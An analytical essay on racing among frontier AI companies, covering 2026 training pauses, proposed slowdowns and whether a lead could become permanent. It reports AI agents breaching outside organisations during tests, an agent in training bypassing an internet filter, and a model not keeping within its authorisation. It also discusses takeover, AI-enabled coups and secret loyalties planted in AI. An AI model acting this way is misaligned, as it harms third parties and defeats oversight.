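If AI-assisted research helped the leader pull away, the leader's margin over the next company should have grown. The margin was 1.2 points at the end of June 2024, 7.5 at the end of that year, 1.7 in June 2025, 2.0 in December 2025 and 0.8 in June 2026. The largest by far, at the end of 2024, came before AI did much of the research.

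But the question can't be settled with these five figures, because the margin depends so much on the date. At the end of April 2026 it was 5.8 points. Two months later a different company led by 0.8 points, and in early September OpenAI led again, by up to 4.5 points. Over the same period, AI's share of Anthropic's research was rising quickly.

The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI gives each one a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The old and new leaders' ranges overlap in eight of the table's nine changes between companies, all except o1-mini's. Those eight changes could still be real, but the scores alone are weak evidence of who was ahead.

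Epoch also re-estimates old scores whenever it adds models or tests, and it switched to a new statistical method on 4 November 2026. Globaia now gives GPT-4 a score of 122, whereas Epoch's September data gave it 126. Fable 5.2 scores 174, seven points more than GPT-6 Astra did in September. That gain would be more than five months' progress in about two months, but some of it may come from the recalculation.

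Unreleased models are a bigger problem, because a lead built on them doesn't appear in the index. METR's inside look at Anthropic provides some evidence about such models. According to Globaia's summary, the scores of Anthropic's released and internal models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast.

When METR added other companies' models to the calculation, the increase fell to 1.4 times. METR thinks the lower figure would be closer to the truth if Anthropic had been behind in 2025, because part of its fast progress would then have been catching up. Anthropic was behind on the public scores in late September 2025, when its best model scored 146.9 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150. But METR also thinks other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the tests, in which case 1.4 is too low.

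### A new method, a bigger run or an earlier release

Reasoning models are the clearest case of a new method changing the lead. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Anthropic held the record at the time, with 130 points, and o1-mini raised it to 136.6, the largest increase in the table.

DeepSeek's R1 passed that score 130 days later, but by then OpenAI had o1, which scored 142.7. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within a point of o1 in February 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook o1 on 31 March. The new method had kept OpenAI in the lead for about six and a half months.

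A rival that ignored reasoning would have fallen further behind. GPT-4.5, the best model without it, was still five points below o1 in February 2025. Epoch finds that the best models without reasoning improved by about six points a year, compared with 14 for those with it. Reasoning gave OpenAI a lead of months, and then every leading company needed it.

A larger training run probably helped GPT-6 Astra. The newsletter Latent Space calls it the first model from Stargate, OpenAI's programme to build very large data centres. Astra scored six points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released eight weeks earlier, and a gain of that size usually takes nearly five months. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research and large bets on the main stage of training, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and alignment, so scale explains only part of the gain.

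More computing power doesn't guarantee first place. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, finished just behind OpenAI's o3-pro. Four weeks later OpenAI set a new record with GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 calculations to train Grok 4 and that OpenAI used less than a seventh as many to train GPT-5, though both estimates are speculative.

Sometimes the lead changes because a company releases a model sooner. Google took first place with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) reports that OpenAI then brought forward a model codenamed Garlic. Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal 'code red'* reports that the company also paused less important projects to concentrate on its main models.

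OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December and regained the lead 23 days after Google's launch. Three weeks is too short for a large training run, so OpenAI must have done most of the work before that launch. Google's lead was short partly because OpenAI's next model was already almost ready.

Governments can also affect the timing. During the 19 days when export controls kept Fable 5 off the market, Anthropic still held the record on Epoch's index, but the best model on sale was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro.

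### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning aimed at preparing its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios' August article *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

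Anthropic had its own incidents, in which its models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

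OpenAI had to stop again in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI ended that run, and by the 25th it had said it would also pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

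The forecasting site FutureSearch reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its most advanced models on 1 October, under strict containment with no live internet access. It describes a single pause that began in the summer, but *Path to Astra* says the largest run restarted in August. Both accounts can be right if the September incident stopped that run again, in which case the second stop lasted at most 11 days.

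The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's next top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

### Did rivals gain from them?

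The summer pauses had no visible effect on the ranking. OpenAI took first place with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run. Most of Astra's training must have come earlier, so any delay from the pause would affect later models. At the usual pace, two weeks of progress also adds only 0.6 points, which is too small a change to show up in the index. Anthropic paused some of its training too, so the effect on the gap between the two companies would have been even smaller.

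Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably hurt OpenAI more. If it had come out in October, OpenAI might have held the record for longer. Instead, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra's score 67 days after that model's release. But a typical record lasts only seven weeks, so Anthropic could well have caught up anyway. Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

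The damage to OpenAI looks limited. GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the top two models on Epoch's index by mid-November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts it 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost, though OpenAI chose the comparison. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI also rates it as the first model it has released to reach its High level for AI self-improvement.

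### Does a faster company lose more by pausing?

Suppose a leader is four points ahead and gains 29 points a year, the pace METR found at Anthropic, while its follower gains 15. If the leader stops for a month, the follower gains 1.25 points and the lead shrinks to 2.75. Without the pause, the lead would have grown to almost 5.2 points, so the pause makes it about 2.4 points smaller than it would have been. For a leader that gained only 15 points a year, the difference would be 1.25 points.

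The faster leader can recover, though. Once it resumes, it gains almost 1.2 points a month on the follower, so the gap returns to four points in about five weeks. A leader no faster than its follower doesn't regain the 1.25 points unless something else changes. Both leaders lose one month of their lead during the pause. At 15 points a year, the follower needed 3.2 months to reach the leader's level at the time before the pause, and needs 2.2 months after it.

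This assumes that all progress stops, which overstates the setback from pausing only training. Researchers can use the time to plan the next run, and the company can use its chips for other work. OpenAI's September pause also covered the use of its most capable models with tools, which AI needs to run experiments. The more research a company has handed over to its AI, the more of its work such a pause interrupts.

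Globaia's summary of the AI Futures Project's forecasts gives a rough idea of how much progress a company would lose by going without AI. The forecasters calculate from METR's estimates that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the company's staff carried on without AI, its pace would fall from 29 points a year to about 17, so it would lose about one point a month. It could lose more if staff have got used to leaving work to AI and are slow to take it back.

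### What would a coordinated slowdown do to the ranking?

A company that stops alone lets its rivals catch up, so several AI executives want the industry to slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Altman agreed that AI development needed pacing, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the Indian news agency ANI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes a joint call by AI executives for a slowdown.

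Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Meta and Musk's xAI both trail the leaders, so a company's place in the race doesn't seem to determine its view of a slowdown.

According to Globaia, the *AI 2027* team went further in November and called for a pause or a substantial slowdown, ideally starting with an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

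The effect on the ranking would depend on what companies agreed to limit. If every company halved its pace, a two-point gap would still be two points, but the follower would need 14 weeks to close it instead of seven. The leader would probably stay in front for longer, unless followers kept copying at their old speed. If every company stopped completely, the order would stay the same during the pause.

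A ceiling on capability would help followers more. The leader would have to wait there while the others caught up, and they would all restart from about the same level. Whoever had the most chips or the best unused ideas would then have the advantage. An agreement that limited only releases would freeze the public ranking while the companies' internal models kept improving. Outside evaluators could help, because rivals have no other reliable way to check that a company has slowed down.

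Every record holder on Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States, so an agreement among American companies would cover every recent leader. But when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it was only about five points behind Fable 5, or about four months of progress at the usual pace. If American companies stopped for longer than that and Moonshot kept going at full speed, Moonshot would take the lead.

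Moonshot would probably slow down as well, because it would have no newer American models to learn from. Its progress would then depend on its own research and on whatever it could still copy. *AI 2027* treats theft as a greater concern. It argues that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher and build its own within a few months, so an American company that built one and then paused might have little time before a rival did too.

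## When would a lead become permanent?

GPT-4's 352-day lead is the longest on Epoch's index since 2023. Some researchers and AI executives still expect a leader to eventually get so far ahead that nobody can ever catch up.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine and pieces it together from its supporters' writings. According to the doctrine, once AI does most AI research, progress no longer has to wait for human researchers, and the leader pulls away faster and faster. The leader uses its AI to design and run weapons that can cheaply disable a rival's defences, then forces every other AI programme to stop, by threat or attack. Stopping them would make the lead permanent, because a rival that can keep working might still catch up.

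In January 2025, Amodei suggested more cautiously that a country's temporary lead might become durable. He expected AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. Several American companies would have enough, so he thought the outcome depended on whether China did too. If China didn't, he thought it was unclear whether an American lead would last. If China did, he still didn't expect a stable balance, because China could put more people and money into military uses of equally good AI, and its industrial base might then put it ahead.

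In a pitch to investors quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Companies behind the leaders, such as Meta and Moonshot, have stayed close so far, but neither has taken the lead.

A lead becomes permanent only if five conditions are met. The gap must become large, it must give the leader usable power, and both must happen before rivals catch up or strike. The leader must also keep control of its AI and be willing to use its advantage. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones have been, the chance of all five is about 33%.

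### Would the gap grow large enough?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the length of a takeoff with the gaps between rivals in earlier technology races. He used six projects that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important.

| Technology | Who had it first | Months until the other had it |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 |
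| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 |
| Missile with separately aimed warheads | United States | 60 |

None of these leads was permanent. Followers often benefited from spying, published information and knowing that the thing could be done. But most of the leads lasted longer than a takeoff of hours, days or weeks would, so a project with an ordinary lead could finish such a takeoff before anyone else began.

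All six projects needed factories and test sites, but Bostrom thinks mathematical inventions may be a closer match for AI. In the early 1970s, British government cryptographers knew two of the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. Academics discovered them independently in 1976 and 1978. Secrecy gave Britain a lead of several years but didn't stop others from having the same ideas.

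The outcome of a takeoff lasting about a year is harder to predict. In Bostrom's example, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover, where it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. A leader with a six-month head start finishes three months before its follower reaches the crossover. If the head start is two months, which is closer to the recent gaps between American companies, the follower passes the crossover a month before the leader finishes. The leader is then the only one with superintelligence for two months instead of six, and faces a rival whose AI is already improving quickly.

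Bostrom also doubts that followers would keep copying as well as they do now. He compares a follower to a racing cyclist who benefits from riding behind others but loses their shelter after dropping too far back. The leader's methods might become too advanced for the follower to understand, or might work only on systems the follower doesn't have. In the simple model of spillovers, copying removes a fixed share of the gap, and the gap eventually settles. If that share falls as the gap grows, the gap may never settle.

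Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a very fast case in Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*. He expects automated researchers to fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less, making AI software at least 100,000 times as efficient. He estimates that this step is as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If the pace were even over the year, a developer with a six-month lead would have software about 320 times as efficient as its follower's, which is half of that step on a log scale. A two-month lead would make it about seven times as efficient, or a sixth of the step.

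A sixth may not be enough. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object that people who expect a decisive advantage seem to imagine a level of AI that can defeat every level below it, including the one just below. A leader at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

Software improvements could also run out, and followers would then close in on the leader. Aschenbrenner doubts that this would happen soon, because the past decade brought gains about as large as those he expects and today's methods are still crude. He may be right. The dominance doctrine allows for growth to stop eventually, but it requires the limit to be far enough away for the leader to act before its rivals reach it too.

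### Turning better AI into power

Amadori and colleagues list weapons that include drone swarms, missile defences, cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate, and factories that expand production enormously. Several of these take a lot of building. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who, based on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, doubt that a country could quickly turn AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and robotics has been slow to improve.

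Aschenbrenner expects older militaries to become hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years". Leads in AI last for weeks or months, so a follower a few months behind will have similar AI for most of the time the leader spends building its new forces.

Slow construction makes the leader's time lead less valuable without shortening it. Suppose robot factories double a country's stock of drones every six months, and AI software doubles in efficiency every month. A leader three months ahead has software eight times as efficient as the follower's but only 1.4 times as many drones.

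Size would also be a problem for a company. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. If it became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces, and a 10,000-fold increase would give it only a modest share of world output. OpenAI's reported revenue is now about 70 times that budget, so by this crude measure a 140-fold increase for OpenAI would match a 10,000-fold increase for Christiano's team.

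*Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* argues that a small edge in one kind of attack could be enough to make a lead permanent, if defenders can't stop that attack. Attackers often adopt new technology sooner, and they need to succeed only once. But an attacker also has to survive the consequences. An AI that destroyed the economy would need its own power plants, and a country that released a disease might infect its own people. The argument is therefore strongest for attacks that can be aimed precisely, such as hacking.

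People on both sides of this dispute cite the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred soldiers with better weapons defeated states of millions. Commenters in the reading group objected that disease killed many of the defenders and that large numbers of local rebels joined the Spanish. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find human allies too. A leading country certainly could, by offering them its technology, which would take fewer factories than building an army. Like the Aztecs' enemies, who later regretted siding with the Spanish, these allies would have to believe that they'd do better under the leader than under its rival.

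### Could a rival still strike back?

A country with nuclear weapons can deter a much stronger one if it could still retaliate after a surprise attack, which is known as second-strike capability. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think-tank, described three ways in which AI might remove this capability. A country leading in AI could find and destroy all its rival's weapons at once, cut the links between the rival's commanders and their forces, or build defences that stop the rival's missiles.

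Submarines make the first way very difficult. Seawater blocks radar, modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other, and the search area covers tens of millions of square miles. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the other side can add decoys and noise. The search also has to be almost perfect, because one submarine may carry up to 200 warheads. If a rival has ten submarines at sea and the leader has an independent 95% chance of finding each, the leader will find all ten only about 60% of the time.

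Missile launchers that move by road are an easier target. Armies already have more satellite images than people can study, and AI is well suited to sorting through them. The defender can hide launchers under bridges and nets, move them at night, build decoys or, in a crisis, shoot at the satellites. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider an attack on command networks the most plausible route, but nobody can rehearse one on the real target. A president would have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons, perhaps thousands, based on an untested prediction.

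Aschenbrenner thinks an AI lead could overcome all this. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his Situational Awareness, predicts a decisive military advantage. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he says this advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents, since robot factories, for example, could produce thousands of interceptors for every missile. But a rival would see the factories being built and could respond by building more missiles or attacking early.

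Better analysis of existing intelligence would be harder to notice. Winter-Levy thinks the danger depends on whether AI improves faster than the other side's armed forces can adapt. In a fast takeoff, a country's launchers might become easy to find months before it realised and moved them. He still expects limits, because the attacker's forces would also need time to test the new system, change their plans and train. Fast progress therefore seems more likely to create a few dangerous months than a safe and permanent advantage.

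Deterrence makes a follower harder to coerce, but it doesn't keep the follower level with the leader. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and nuclear weapons have done nothing to close that gap, but they limit how far the United States can push Russia on the matters Russia cares about most. Similarly, a country with a secure deterrent could fall further and further behind in AI, but the leader would have trouble forcing it to shut down its AI programme, which is the last step of the dominance doctrine.

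Rivals could also try to stop the leader much earlier. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the AI company Scale, argue that no superpower would wait while another built AI that could overpower it. The threatened superpower would disable the project, first through covert sabotage or hacking and, if those failed, by bombing data centres. Knowing this, each side would hold back. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In one of its scenarios, an American project gets ahead of China without producing superintelligence or any new weapon. China still treats the attempt as a severe escalation, even though the balance of power has hardly changed.

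Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find the idea worth studying but unstable. Wrecking a data centre doesn't undo progress in algorithms and chips, so sabotage would delay AI without stopping it. Hacking has rarely caused severe damage to a chosen target, even in wars between countries that are good at it. A well-defended project could also use its own AI to fix security flaws, which might leave missiles as the only threat that works. A country might fire missiles because it wrongly believed that a rival was secretly training a dangerous model.

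The threat also works only if the rival notices in time. If the decisive part of a takeoff happened inside one company within a few weeks, a foreign government would have to detect it, believe it and agree on a response in that time. A leader can use sabotage too. Bostrom expected that a project far enough ahead might disrupt its competitors' work, which would extend its lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a determined state, which gives a rival a less dangerous option than bombing.

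### Would the leader control its own AI?

According to Amadori and colleagues, people who expect dominance and people who expect extinction largely agree about how powerful AI will become, but disagree about whether its operators will be able to control it. If the operators can't, the developer gains nothing from its lead, because any decisive advantage would belong to the AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the conditions that make a lead grow fastest also make this outcome more likely. They use a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that compares how capable an AI the developer has built with how capable an AI it can handle safely, as both change over time. When the AI's capability is about to exceed what the developer can handle safely, the developer has to pause. A leader with a narrow lead can't pause for long, and one trying to make that lead decisive has a reason not to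 pause at all.

Supporters of racing reply that safety research needs advanced AI. Methods that work on weak models may fail on strong ones, and strong models could do much of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it. That wouldn't matter if AI sped up safety research just as much. But the developer would have to devote enough of its AI and chips to that research when it could use them to get further ahead in the race.

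The leading companies don't claim to have solved the problem. In other passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, Amodei bets that methods for examining a model's inner workings will become reliable within five to ten years, but he expected extremely capable AI as early as 2026 or 2027. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that poor control can already delay a leader.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a scoring system to describe the usual reasoning for why two countries would race. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Racing therefore scores higher whatever the other country does. They then lower the score for both racing from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the score for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage may never come.

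With the new scores, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. But if its rival races, it gets 1 point by racing too and 0 by holding back, so racing is never the worse choice. Their case against racing therefore depends on their claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. They may be right, but a government that distrusts its rival is unlikely to count on that. They also say they are unsure what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because a catastrophe could be worse than losing.

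### Would the leader use its advantage?

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it let the monopoly end. Bostrom recounts that the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann supported attacking the Soviet Union, or threatening to, before it had a bomb. The American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, which would have given control of nuclear technology to an international agency. Stalin refused because he expected the Soviet Union to be outvoted.

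This may be a case of restraint or of weakness. Winter-Levy stresses restraint, since American leaders didn't want another war and didn't think the public would accept a surprise attack. One commenter in the reading group doubted that an attack would have worked, because the Soviet Union had survived losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Losing a few cities might only have provoked it into taking the rest of Europe. Bostrom says only that the United States may have had a decisive advantage.

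Bostrom also lists reasons why people might hold back even when they could win. Governments value each additional gain less than the last, dislike gambling with what they have, follow moral rules and don't know how a conquest would turn out. A country that is already safe and rich has little reason to accept an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed. He warns that a superintelligent AI acting on its own might have none of these inhibitions.

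Some supporters of an American lead hope to make it last without a war. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once the United States was clearly winning. China would accept limits on advanced AI, and the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. Amodei has written hopefully of an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. Both plans would work only if the leader's advantage were so obvious that the other side gave up, and if the other side believed the leader's promises.

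A lead would then be permanent only if the leader never stopped enforcing it. If software efficiency kept improving threefold a year, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years. The leader might enforce a ban at first by monitoring a few enormous data centres, but it would eventually have to monitor much smaller ones too, unless it could also keep new methods from spreading. Its own AI might make such surveillance possible, but every future government would have to want to continue it.

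### Companies and countries

A country can hold a lasting lead even as its companies overtake one another. The record on Epoch's index, for example, has passed among US companies since 2023. The durable advantage Amodei describes would likewise belong to the United States and its allies, whichever company led.

A company's own government is a more immediate obstacle to a permanent lead than any foreign rival. Bostrom expects governments to nationalise a project on their territory if they think it is close to a takeoff. Christiano thinks an economically dominant company is much more likely to lose its assets by force than to seize everyone else's. A government could also merge the leading companies, which might bring the best models and the most chips together for the first time. The American government has already used export controls to take Anthropic's newest models off the market temporarily.

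A government can take control of a company's AI because the company's chips, staff and electricity are all in places where governments have police. Bostrom uses the Manhattan Project to distinguish the people who build a technology from those who control it. About 130,000 people worked on the atomic bomb at the project's peak, but the American government decided what to do with it.

AI could weaken that control. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that a few executives or officials, or even one person, might command millions of superintelligent AI systems. An ordinary coup needs the cooperation of soldiers and civil servants, but AI workers could replace many of those who might refuse. Someone inside the developer could also give the AI a secret loyalty before the government adopted it. Every copy would share that loyalty, so one act of tampering could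 affect an entire AI workforce.

A small group might therefore seize the government of a country that had won the race. Amadori and colleagues call this a "snap coup" and think democracies would be especially exposed, because whoever controlled the AI would no longer need voters, courts or taxpayers. Fear of such a coup could also start the conflict early, because it would give the government a reason to take over the leading company well before the company's AI was strong enough to resist.

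A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it to carry out the coup, and can't easily use other people to keep it in check while the coup is under way. If the AI had goals of its own, the coup would give it an excellent opportunity to pursue them.
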